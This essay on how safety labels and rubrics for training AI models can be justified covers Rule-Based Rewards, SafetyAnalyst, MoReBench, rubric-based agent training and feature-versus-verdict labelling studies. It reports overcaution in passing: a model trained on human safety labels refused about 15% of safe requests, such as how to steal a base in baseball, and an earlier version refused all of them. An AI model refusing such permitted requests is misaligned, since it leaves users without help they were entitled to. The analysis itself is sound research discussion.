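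If Hart is right, a rubric justifies labels in clear cases, but a label on a borderline case is the rater's own decision and needs some other justification. If Dworkin is right, a label on a borderline case can still be mistaken, so a developer should ask for the rater's reasons and check them.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, goes further than Hart. Drawing on Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher of interpretation, Razeghi argues that what a principle requires becomes definite only when someone applies it to a case, so adding principles to a constitution can't remove the need for judgement. A label that records only which response is better then hides how the rater made that judgement. Razeghi is right about the hidden judgement, but the general claim seems too strong. Hardly anyone would need to deliberate over whether instructions for bribing an official help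 with illegal activity. Razeghi relies on Buyl and colleagues' finding that principles often conflict or don't favour either response, but this fits Hart's view at least as well, because the principles do settle which response is better in other pairs.

Courts manage despite the regress because they have more than the written law to guide them. Judges have similar training, higher courts correct lower ones, and precedent requires courts to follow earlier decisions. Once a court has ruled that a mobility scooter is not a vehicle, the next judge can compare an electric bicycle with it. The comparison still takes judgement, so precedent doesn't end the regress in theory, but it narrows the choices and gives the losing side a specific ruling to cite.

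Labelling has some of this practice but lacks much of it. Raters share a language and some training, and graders learn from overlapping text, so they agree on many clear cases. But a rater who picks response A usually leaves no written opinion for the next rater to follow, and the user in Lisbon can't appeal. Buyl and colleagues add that courts develop the law one case at a time, whereas a deployed model can repeat one discretionary choice across millions of conversations.

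Razeghi recommends recording why one principle overrode another, as judges do in their opinions. This would take time, and people sometimes invent reasons after they have chosen. But later raters could follow or dispute a recorded decision, such as one that a crisis number counts as help only if it works where the user is. Without such records, a developer who says that a label follows from the rubric is also relying on the unwritten habits of whoever applied it.

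### Who may write the rubric

A company may decide that its assistant won't produce lists of swear words, just as a newspaper may set its own house style. That decision is enough to justify labeling such a list "breaks our policy", but not "harmful" or "morally unacceptable", because a company can't make a response harmful by declaring it so. The company's right to choose also counts for less when its assistant affects people who never agreed to use it.

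Public input is meant to give a rubric a broader mandate. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on principles. The participants submitted over 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, according to He and colleagues. The organisers kept statements that reached a threshold of support within the different opinion groups, then reworded them as instructions to choose the response that is "more" of a given quality.

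The participants had voted on sentences, however, and people can support the same sentence while expecting different things from it. Legislators sometimes pass vague laws for this reason, as He and colleagues observe. Nearly everyone can endorse "respect privacy", including a husband who thinks it doesn't apply to his wife's messages. The grader that later applies the sentence has to use one interpretation, which the participants did not vote on. The organisers also had to do some filtering of the proposals, one of which was that an AI must protect its existence at all costs. This filtering gave them power over the result.

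In 2025, OpenAI tried a method based more closely on actual cases, which it calls collective alignment. It asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to rank possible responses to contested prompts, compared their rankings with its Model Spec, and revised parts of the document. Judging responses shows what people want in practice better than voting on general statements does. The public's role is still advisory, because the company chooses the prompts and decides which disagreements deserve a revision.

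### Rubrics by moral philosophers

Experts have a different claim to authority, because they may notice considerations that others miss. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with a doctorate or equivalent experience related to moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. The dilemmas range from whether to eat a friend's unappetising meal to whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

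Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and one that does the reverse scores 0. A second expert reviewed each rubric and could edit it. When two experts judged separately whether responses met the criteria, their kappa was 0.75. This measures how consistently experts apply a finished rubric. It doesn't show that two philosophers working alone would have written similar rubrics, since the reviewer started from the first expert's text.

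The criteria assess reasoning and are not supposed to favor any particular conclusion. To check this, the researchers had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions to 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. A test with 30 dilemmas could miss a modest bias, but the result suggests that the rubrics largely work as intended. This limits their use for labeling responses "morally acceptable", because a response can score well whichever action it recommends.

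The wording of the criteria strongly affects the scores. The benchmark's instructions require each criterion to reflect what most good responses would include, without depending on one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 of the criteria against this requirement and rewrite those that failed, and a second model reviewed the changes. They changed 44% of these criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some original criteria had asked for several things at once, or required a response to make a point in a particular manner, such as "honestly".

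Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original rubrics made models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. That is partly right, since criteria that violate the benchmark's own instructions are a poor basis for a low score. But making a test easier raises scores whether or not the test was too hard. Under the rewritten rubrics, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the new criteria barely distinguish them. Both models may reason well about these dilemmas, or the rewrite may have removed demands that separated good reasoning from adequate reasoning. Choosing between these explanations requires judging which demands belonged in the rubrics, and philosophers can disagree about that too.

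In a second comparison, models wrote their own rubrics. According to a grader, rubrics by three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics on a sample of 100 dilemmas. The much smaller Mistral 7B reached 86%, so this test may be too generous to reveal differences in quality. The criteria each side added are more informative. On dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, the philosophers more often included points about careers, institutions and general duties that the models had missed. The models far more often added criteria about balanced framing or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. A developer who replaced the philosophers with a model would therefore probably reward somewhat different qualities.

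### What raters say when they have room to comment

Raters also notice things that a rubric's author left out, but a form with only fixed options gives them nowhere to record these. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, had 637 people rate AI-generated images for harm and say whether each was biased, sexually explicit or violent. The form also had an optional comment box, where raters left 5,372 comments on 1,000 images and their prompts.

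Many comments raised issues the categories did not cover. Raters mentioned fear 233 times, often about images they had not marked as harmful. Some treated a distorted face as a sign of pain, although the developers would probably have called it a technical fault. Others judged the prompt separately from the image. One wrote that the image wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is", despite instructions to focus on the image.

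The comments can't show how common these reactions are, because a third of the raters left none and about one in seven left more than 20. Some reactions also don't belong in a rubric, since a comment like "Eww" is a weak reason to call an image unsafe. Comments are more useful for finding missing questions, which the developer can then ask every rater.

Rubrics often don't specify who might suffer the harm. Wang and colleagues asked raters to score separately, on a scale from 0 to 4, how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it. Every ethnic group and both genders gave higher average scores for harm to others, but the gap ranged from 0.14 points among Black raters to 0.39 among Latinx raters. If a rubric contains only the question "how harmful is this?", each rater has to decide whose harm to count, so two groups could follow it faithfully and still give different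 labels.

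## Labels built from checkable features

A rater can say whether a reply contains a phone number without deciding whose harm counts. A developer can ask raters or graders many such questions, record the answers as feature labels, and use a fixed procedure to calculate the verdict from them. Anyone who disputes the verdict can look for the wrong answer. But the method is no more neutral than its questions, and many features in current use already contain the judgement they are supposed to support.

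### Four ways to check a feature

Developers use different kinds of features to label responses, but a feature is checkable only if someone can tell whether a response has it without first deciding whether that response is harmful or morally acceptable.

| How to check it | Example | What would settle a dispute | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text | Contains an apology | Reading it again | Yes |
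| Compare it with an outside fact | The hotline serves the user's country | Looking it up, or calling | Yes |
| Predict an effect | Would help someone cause injury | Evidence of what people do with the text | In principle, but rarely when the label is given |
| Evaluate | Is judgmental | Agreement on how much criticism is too much | No |

Checking a feature by reading the text is the safest method, though some cases are borderline, such as whether "I'm afraid I can't help" is an apology. Facts outside the text are just as objective, but a grader that can't look them up has to guess.

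A prediction meets the definition if it names an effect, such as injury, that people can recognise without having judged the response. A researcher could test such a prediction by giving the text to novices and measuring how much further they get with it, but researchers seldom run such a study before labelling. The grader in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) scores responses from 0 to 100 for "operational uplift", meaning practical help towards a harmful goal, and is told to ignore the mere mention of a dangerous topic. Uplift is a sensible thing to measure, but the researchers validated the grader's scores by comparing them with another model's predictions, the scores Claude Opus 4.8 gave to 820 examples. Neither set of scores was tested against what an attacker could actually do.

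"Judgmental" doesn't meet the definition of a checkable feature because it means, roughly, criticising someone more than they deserve, so anyone who applies the word has to decide first how much criticism was deserved. A developer can often replace it with a description that a reader can check against the text, such as "criticises the user's request or morals". But that description also covers some responses that many people wouldn't call judgmental, such as telling a user that their plan to fake a drug trial would hurt patients.

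Dividing a verdict into parts does not make the parts checkable. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a grader considers a response under ten headings, such as self-harm and hate speech, and the researchers measure how strongly the grader leans towards "Safe" or "Unsafe" under each. This replaces one verdict label with ten, which may help someone find the source of a problem, but each label still needs a justification.

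### From a policy to a reward

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, which Mu and colleagues described in 2024, are the origin of much of the current work. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since it launched GPT-4. It has six steps:

1. **Write the policies.** A content policy sorts users' requests into categories. The published example covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy then assigns each category a type of response: comply, refuse briefly with an apology, or decline gently while acknowledging the user's distress.
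2. **List propositions.** These are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "expresses an unambiguous statement of inability to comply". There are 21.
3. **Grade each reply.** A language model reads the request and the reply and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes the value of that feature.
4. **Write ranking rules.** For each type of response, these specify which combinations of propositions are ideal, less good or unacceptable. A brief, polite refusal is ideal for a request for malware and unacceptable for a question about baseball.
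5. **Fit the weights.** A model writes four replies to each request: one ideal, two flawed and one with forbidden content. A program then looks for feature weights that put the four in the order the rules require.
6. **Add the scores.** The weighted features are added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

In symbols, for a prompt p and a reply c:

R_total(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

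Each φ is the value of a feature and each w is its weight. There are between 18 and 23 features, depending on the type of response. Five are overall grades calculated from the propositions, such as the probability that a reply is "ideal", and the rest are the propositions themselves.

To fit the weights, the program takes each pair in which reply a should rank above reply b and applies this penalty:

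max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

The penalty is zero once the better reply scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights. Reinforcement learning then uses the total score directly, so developers don't need to train a second reward model to imitate the rules.

### Three replies to one request

In a hypothetical example, a user asks how to empty an elderly neighbour's bank account without anyone noticing, and the behaviour policy calls for a brief refusal. One reply refuses politely, another refuses and tells the user they should be ashamed, and a third explains how to do it.

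| Feature | Weight | Clean refusal | Scolding refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an apology | +0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Says it can't help | +1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Is judgmental | −1.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gives the requested method | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score from features** | | 1.45 | −0.40 | −4.00 |
| **Score for helpfulness** | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| **Total** | | 1.95 | 0.10 | −1.50 |

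The helpfulness score alone would rank compliance first. Adding the features puts the clean refusal first, the scolding refusal second and compliance last. Each reply scores more than one point above the next, so these weights incur no penalty.

Suppose someone dislikes scolding so much that they change its weight from −1.5 to −4. The scolding refusal drops to −2.15, below the reply that explains the theft, even though every feature label is the same and the grader has made no mistake. The fitting step would reject the new weight, with a penalty of 1.65 for that pair, but only because the ranking rules put compliance last. Those rules came from people who thought that helping a thief is worse than being rude to one. They are surely right, but they could not have learned this by checking replies for features such as apologies.

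### How it compared with human feedback

Mu and colleagues tested three versions of a large model, each trained on different data. Members of the research team judged the replies without knowing which version had produced each one.

| Training | Replies free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
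| Rule-Based Rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which is pulled towards the lower one. Rule-Based Rewards scored 97.1 and human feedback scored 91.7. The model trained on human feedback was the safest of the three, but it scored lower because it refused about 15% of the safe requests. In one sample, it refused to explain how to steal a base in baseball. F1 gives equal weight to needless refusals and unsafe answers, so a developer who thinks unsafe answers are much worse could reasonably prefer the model with the lower score.

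Some of that excessive caution came from gaps in the data. A first model trained on the human labels refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the safe requests in its training data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model had never properly learned to give needless refusals low scores. The researchers added refusals by hand and trained again, and the 91.7 is from this second attempt. Rule-Based Rewards avoid the problem because they penalise a needless refusal whenever the model produces one in training. This is a practical advantage, but it is little evidence of whether the labels are right, since the judges were applying the same OpenAI policy that the rules were written to enforce.

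Most of the 21 propositions concern the style and form of a reply. OpenAI's later work gives more weight to consequences. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and gives credit for indirect help, such as a safer alternative. OpenAI used it for GPT-5 and presents it as the next step after Rule-Based Rewards. Severity indicates potential harm better than tone does, but it is much harder to check.

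### Adding up predicted effects

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a whole system out of predictions. They first presented it as *HarmAnalyst*. It takes a user's prompt, supposes that an assistant complies in full, and has a language model draw up a "harm-benefit tree":

- the stakeholders, meaning everyone who might be affected;
- the actions that might harm or benefit each of them;
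- the effects of each action, such as injury, financial loss or better access to information.

Each effect has a likelihood (low is under 30%, high is over 70%), one of four grades of severity, and a note of whether it is immediate. A separate formula turns the tree into a score:

harmfulness = sum over all effects of (action weight × likelihood weight × severity weight × timing weight)

Benefits are added as negative numbers, after a further discount reduces their size. The system labels a prompt unsafe if the total is above zero. The formula has 28 adjustable weights, 16 of them for categories of harmful action such as deception or defamation. Because the system works from a hypothetical reply, its label applies to the prompt and can't be reused for the reply an assistant actually wrote.

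One of the published examples is the prompt "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" The three largest harms, all classed under deception, contribute 0.21, 0.07 and 0.07 to the total. The three largest benefits contribute −0.13 each. With the smaller effects included, the total is −0.05, so the prompt narrowly counts as safe. A bank that wanted a stricter filter could double the weight on deception, which would add at least 0.35 and make the prompt unsafe. Anyone could see what the bank had changed, which is rarely true when a company retrains an ordinary classifier.

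In the same example, the label depends on how finely the language model happened to divide up the consequences, which is a poor reason for a safety label. Two of the three large benefits are nearly the same: organisations can pass the information on to their customers, and they can use it in their security training. If the model had merged these two, the score would have been +0.08 and the prompt would have counted as unsafe.

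The weights need the same scrutiny. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues fitted them to 250 prompts already labeled harmful and 250 already labeled benign. Defamation received the highest weight among harmful actions, above harm to children. A benefit counted for only 7.59% as much as a comparable harm. Effects with a low likelihood received almost no weight, and since "low" covers anything under 30%, that would include a one-in-four chance of someone's death. The weights are the numbers that best reproduce one dataset's labels, and few people would defend them as moral priorities. The researchers themselves suspect that those labels undervalued helpfulness. Using the fitted weights to justify the same labels would be circular.

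The predictions at the bottom of the tree can also be unreliable. When 126 people reviewed samples of the features, the paper reports "broad agreement", but they judged the final system's harmful effects plausible in only 54% of ratings. The tree can also omit a harm entirely, and adjusting the weights can't correct for that. One test prompt asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under 12 months, which can cause botulism, and the system didn't list any physical harm to the babies.

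SafetyAnalyst did well as a classifier, with an average F1 of 81.2 on public tests, compared with 71.7 for the best specialised alternative. GPT-4 scored 81.6 when just asked for a verdict, so itemising the consequences brought no gain in accuracy over GPT-4. Randomly shuffling the severity grades hardly changed the results, with F1 going from 90.9 to 90.7 on one set of prompts. Severity should matter a great deal to whether something is harmful, so the small change is probably due to the test labels, which a system can match without using severity.

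### Choosing rules for each pair

A fixed list of features will include many that are irrelevant to a given request. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, propose selecting features separately for each pair of responses. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each rule, a grader answers "Yes", "No" or "Irrelevant" to whether a response follows it, and the score is the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No". The method then picks the five rules on which the two responses differ most, with a bonus for rules related to the prompt, and labels the response with the higher average score on those five as preferred. To save time, they trained a small model to predict which five rules the method would pick.

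The researchers trained a reward model on about 1,000 pairs labelled this way and tested it on the safety section of RewardBench, a public benchmark of paired responses with known answers. It scored 95.1%, up from 92.7% before this training, and led the public ranking in January 2025. The model correctly preferred a refusal on 124 of 136 questions that an assistant shouldn't answer, up from 105, but it correctly preferred an answer on only 233 of 250 innocent questions containing alarming words, down from 241. When the researchers relabelled the data that Bai and colleagues had collected from human raters, the new labels also raised the overall score and lowered the score on innocent questions.

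Using all 100 rules gave 93.9%, so selecting five added 1.2 points, or about nine of the 740 test items. A gap of that size is hard to interpret because the researchers chose five after trying several numbers of rules on the same benchmark.

Some of the rules are checkable features, such as whether a response includes explicit sexual content or states that an AI wrote it, but many are not. Others require the grader to judge which response "creates the most positive impact" or "best promotes social good". These amount to the overall verdict that the rules were supposed to break into parts, and a grader that can reach it directly doesn't need the other 98 rules.

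Another problem is that the rules on which two replies differ most aren't necessarily the ones that matter for the request. In one published example, a user asks the assistant to talk like Chandler, the sarcastic character from the sitcom *Friends*. One reply is friendly and the other is sarcastic. The five rules with the largest differences include avoiding rudeness, avoiding judgmental language and keeping a polite tone, so the friendly reply wins. The researchers think this makes sense, but the user asked for sarcasm.

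Li, Gao and colleagues do offer a proof that picking the largest differences is the best strategy. It shows that these rules carry the most information about a hidden "true" preference, on two assumptions:

1. If two responses differ by d on a rule, the rule favours the truly better response with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).
2. Given which response is truly better, the rules err independently.

The proof depends almost entirely on the first assumption. The *Friends* replies differed by 1.76 on rudeness, so under that assumption the less rude reply is truly better with probability 0.85. The proof gives no evidence that rudeness matters that much in a comedy impression. The second assumption is also doubtful, because rudeness, judgmental language and impoliteness are nearly the same complaint counted three times.

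### Checking what an agent did

Agents, which are models that act through software tools, leave a record of their actions, and a program can check much of it without a grader. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to train agents. Its rubrics have four parts: which tools the agent called, what it entered into them, what it told the user, and whether it finished the task. Each part has yes-or-no criteria, such as "checked the balance before making the payment" or "kept the amount below 1,000". Ordinary code checks every criterion except whether the agent refused, which a language model checks.

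The score for each part runs from −1, if the agent met none of the criteria, to 1, if it met them all. The total is a weighted average, with weights that depend on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Tools | Inputs | Reply | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Benign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Suppose an agent on a sensitive task meets every criterion except one of two equally important ones about inputs. It scores 0 for inputs and 1 for each of the others, so its total is (2.5 + 0 + 1.5 + 2.5) / 8.5, or about 0.76.

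On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this training cut the average rate of unsafe behaviour on four benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%. A cruder reward, which checked little more than whether the agent refused harmful tasks and used permitted tools on the others, cut it to 24.2%. The score for ordinary tool use fell from 83.7 to 79.5. With the larger Qwen3-14B, the advantage over the cruder reward nearly disappeared (24.8% against 26.4%), so the benefit of detailed criteria may depend on the model.

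These are some of the most checkable features used in safety training, but a perfectly checkable criterion can still be a bad proxy for what it is meant to detect. The sample rubric forbids any input containing the word "password". That rule would stop an agent from leaking a password, but it would also stop the agent from emailing staff to tell them never to share theirs.

The harder decisions are made before any check runs. A program can confirm that an agent deleted no files, but someone first had to decide that the agent should ask about a request to "clear unnecessary files" instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.1 invents each task as harmful, sensitive or benign and then writes its criteria, so the most important judgment is made before the agent starts. When people revised 200 of the rubrics, their versions were generally stricter. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), which takes a similar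 approach to conversations, a language model writes a rubric for each prompt based on the definition of the prompt's assigned harm category, and a second pass checks and repairs the draft.

### Where people still decide

Rule-Based Rewards first classifies the request, because the category determines which features count in a reply's favour. Mu and colleagues classified requests automatically, and people agreed with 85% of the "comply" classifications and 90% of those for a firm refusal. When the classification is wrong, accurate feature labels still produce the wrong reward, so a polite refusal can earn points for turning away somebody with a harmless question. People also set the policies behind the categories, and the paper assumes that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on them.

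Someone also has to choose the features, and convenience can influence that choice. Under the rules for replies about self-harm, providing *no* resources, such as web links, counts in a reply's favour. This discourages giving a useless American hotline number, but also a Portuguese number that works. The grader judges only the text, which doesn't show whether a number works, so the rules use a feature that the grader can find in the text.

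When the researchers set the weights by hand instead of fitting them by computer, the model refused more safe requests, though with large enough weights it also gave fewer unsafe answers. Fitted weights still depend on human judgement through the ranking rules, and a ranking contains only an order. The better reply needs the same one-point lead to avoid a penalty whether the worse reply is a bit brusque or explains how to build a bomb. A developer who thinks the gap should be a hundred times wider for the bomb instructions has to add that judgement separately.

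The grader depends on a small set of human labels. Researchers at OpenAI marked which propositions were true of 518 replies, then adjusted the grader's instructions to bring its answers closer to theirs. Average accuracy was 44% for the smallest grader, which is worse than tossing a coin, and 94% for the largest. The margins of error suggest that these figures cover all 518 replies, including the 351 set aside for tuning, so accuracy on new replies may be somewhat lower.

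High accuracy doesn't show that a feature is checkable. The largest grader matched the researchers on 91% of replies for both "contains a short apology" and "judgmental", so it had learned their idea of what is judgmental about as well as it had learned to spot an apology. Its lowest accuracy, 83%, was for whether a reply is "complete and accurate", which often depends on facts outside the text.

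High accuracy, like high raw agreement, is easy to achieve when a feature is rare, because always answering no is usually right. The proposition that matters most for safety is "disallowed content", which the paper defines as responding "with content that is unsafe". The smallest grader was right about it 7% of the time and the next size up 93%, as we would expect if the first always answered yes, the second always answered no, and only about 38 of the 518 replies were unsafe. The largest grader was right 97% of the time, which means it made about 16 mistakes. If most of those were unsafe replies that it passed, it missed about a third of the unsafe replies. "Unsafe" is also not a checkable feature. The grader learned it from the researchers' own judgments, which need the same justification as any other rater's.

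## Whether features add up to a verdict

Suppose a developer replaces "unsafe" with a list of properties that anyone can check, and a grader records every one of them correctly. Getting from those records to a verdict still takes an argument:

1. A response breaks the norm if and only if it has at least one of the listed features.
2. People can check whether a response has each feature without first deciding whether it breaks the norm.
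3. Anyone who has checked the features can therefore work out whether the response breaks the norm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and for some norms both premises are true. If a company forbids its assistant to link to gambling sites, checking the links settles whether a reply breaks the rule. Splitting up a judgement can also make it easier, which is why *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, scores replies one criterion at a time instead of giving a single overall score.

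Most real policies have exceptions, and the first premise is false unless the list of features covers them. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), which breaks content moderation policies into their parts, includes rules that restrict violent content but allow it when someone shares it to condemn the violence. A developer can cover this exception by adding "and does not condemn the violence" to the feature. But it is much harder to check whether a post condemns violence than whether it shows blood, so the addition weakens the second premise.

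### One rule, two questions

Balagopalan and colleagues used four invented codes to show that even a rule with three listed features and no exceptions can fail to reproduce people's verdicts.

| Code | An object breaks the code if it | Extra violations from feature labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code for an office or school | Shows a lot of skin, has text or pictures on it, or includes short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
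| School meals | Is high in sugar, contains a lot of fried food, or has less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in a block of flats | Is large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments on a forum | Is negative about race, religion or similar traits, threatens someone, or uses obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people gave each object feature labels, and 20 others gave it verdict labels. The feature group answered yes or no for each of the three features without ever seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if any answer was yes. The verdict group read the code, said whether the object broke it, and then marked which features were present. Since each code forbids exactly those three features, the two methods should give the same result.

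Feature labels produced more violations under all four codes. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, with the other two codes in between. The share rose to 63.3% for contentious meals, where at least 20% of the feature labels disagreed with the majority.

The 3.5% figure is weak evidence by itself. The researchers tested each object at the usual 5% level, so up to 5% of objects could appear to differ by chance. But with 20 people in each group, the test can detect only large gaps, roughly 30 points when opinion is evenly divided. The average over all 2,000 comments is better evidence, and there the gap is small but statistically clear. Comments are also the objects most like an assistant's replies, so the large figures for meals may not apply to AI training.

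People who had read the code might simply have known more about the situation, since "a lot of skin" could mean one thing for an office and another for a beach. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues gave a third group the feature questions and a description of the setting. Their labels still differed from the verdict labels on as many as half of the contentious objects. The extra context made no significant difference to the feature labels for meals and dogs, and for comments it widened the gap from about 4% of objects to about 10%. Asking about features before the verdict had no significant effect, nor did asking whether an object complied with the code instead of whether it broke it.

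The gap carried over into training. Classifiers trained on feature labels found too many violations and predicted people's verdicts less accurately than classifiers trained on verdict labels. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching a small model from feature labels to verdict labels raised its accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature labels and using a larger model raised it by 2.1%. But the researchers scored the models against verdict labels, which was bound to favour models trained on them. The experiment therefore shows how far the two kinds of label diverge, but not which kind is right.

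### Misstated norms or lenient verdicts

The features may misstate the norm. A rule against large dogs presumably exists to prevent noise, damage and fear, and a person applying it may take that purpose into account. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models' judgements of whether someone broke a rule depend on both the rule's wording and its purpose, as people's do. A rater who only answers "is this dog large?" has no reason to consider the rule's purpose, so the feature label may omit part of the norm.

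However, people in the verdict group were less likely to call a dog large, and the same was true of 11 of the 12 features. So they seem to have drawn the boundary of "large" in a different place, rather than calling a harmless Great Dane large but making an exception for it.

The other possibility is that the verdicts are lenient mistakes. The code bans large dogs, and a rater who lets one through has misapplied it. Several later studies of graders bear on this, though none repeats the experiment. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), graders judged reports, some of them flawed. When asked for an overall verdict, Claude Sonnet passed every report that had missed a finding, and Claude Opus passed 75% of them. Six handwritten checks caught every flaw and still passed 95.8% of the correct reports. Unlike the request for an overall verdict, the checklist told the graders to look for missing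 findings.

The same study shows how a checklist can be too strict. When graders used automatically generated checks, 20.8% of correct reports passed the first four, and only 4.2% passed all twelve. A report had to pass every check, so the failures accumulated. Errors accumulate in the same way when any one of three features counts as a violation. If raters wrongly say yes to each feature 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of objects with none of the features will be labeled violations. This is a reason to expect long lists of features to produce too many false violations, but it can't fully explain Balagopalan and colleagues' result, because people also answered the individual feature questions differently.

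Graders can also be strict about single features. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three graders with human experts on whether research plans satisfied the items in a rubric. When the experts said a plan failed an item, the graders agreed 89% to 98% of the time. But they were stricter than the experts overall, probably because they gave less credit for partly satisfying an item.

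Balagopalan and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that people give the benefit of the doubt. Getting a fact wrong merely misdescribes the world, while wrongly finding a violation may hurt somebody. Suppose a rater is confident to degree p that a dog is large, and that a wrongful violation is k times as bad as a missed one. Saying "violation" has an expected cost of k(1 − p), and saying "no violation" has an expected cost of p. The rater should therefore say "violation" only when

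p > k / (k + 1).

If wrongly finding a violation is as bad as missing one, the threshold for a violation verdict is 0.5. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75. A rater who is 60% sure that the dog is large would then be justified in answering yes to the feature question and no to the verdict question.

This explains how both groups could be reasonable, but it doesn't fully fit the results. If raters were worried about hurting people, the gap should be widest for clothes and comments, where the verdict reflects on the person who wore or wrote them, but it was widest for meals and dogs. Vague words may matter more, since raters can set very different thresholds for "large" and "high in sugar".

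A developer should deliberately choose the threshold for labeling a reply harmful. Mislabeling a reply about painkillers can teach an assistant to turn away patients if the label is "harmful", or to endanger them if it is "safe". How much worse one error is than the other depends on the subject, and the wording of a question to raters is a poor way to decide that.

Developers also can't assume that graders share people's leniency. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), models watched videos and said whether a crime was taking place and whether someone should call the police. The researchers' analysis explained only 37% of the variation in GPT's recommendations about calling the police, and less for the other models. Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police around 40% of the time when the video showed no crime. People can have good reasons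 to call the police when there is no crime, so this comparison is loose, but the recommendations also didn't match the models' own answers about whether a crime had occurred.

Clarifying the features does not necessarily bring graders closer to people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) split the rubrics for three datasets into 75 smaller criteria and clarified the ones that five graders disagreed on most. The graders then agreed more with one another, but no more with the human raters than before.

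### When the features point in different directions

In the four invented codes, every feature counts against an object and any one of them is enough. Judging AI responses with a rubric usually requires weighing features against each other. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks how to get to campus. Response A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while response B picks one option and uses at most 12 words. If A's two strengths have weights of 0.35 each and B's two have weights of 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, B wins by the same margin. The rubric lists all four criteria but gives no weights, so even a perfect record of the features doesn't determine which response wins.

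A grader will often pick a winner even when the criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models a record of which response had won on each of five criteria, so the models had no text to misread. They told the models to choose a response only if no criterion favoured the other, and never to go by the majority of criteria. The models made no mistakes when all the criteria favoured the same response or the responses tied on all of them. In 1,345 cases of conflict, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Some of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. All 577 that did not change followed the majority of criteria.

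Models that reason before they answer almost never made this mistake, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgements. They still can't find a trade-off that nobody wrote down. When GPT-6.1-sol judged real text under a rubric with no rule for conflicts, it failed to state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 cases. A later reader of such a label will see a list of criteria and a winner, and may think the winner follows from the criteria.

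Pan and colleagues also report the best evidence that features add up to a verdict. In MultiPref, a public dataset, people compared responses on separate criteria and also chose one overall. When a person's own scores favoured one response on at least one criterion and never favoured the other, the person chose the other response overall in only 0.6% of cases. But when the researchers replaced the person's scores with the average of other people's scores for the same responses, the figure rose to 28.8%.

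A person's feature scores match their own verdict almost perfectly, perhaps partly because people adjust their scores to fit a verdict they have already reached. One person's scores match another person's verdict much less well. If the criteria had been checkable in the way the argument requires, it would have made little difference who checked them.

### Whether any list could be complete

A developer can respond to each of these failures by improving the list. Some philosophers think this can never succeed for morality, because moral verdicts depend on the features of a case in ways that no finite set of rules captures.

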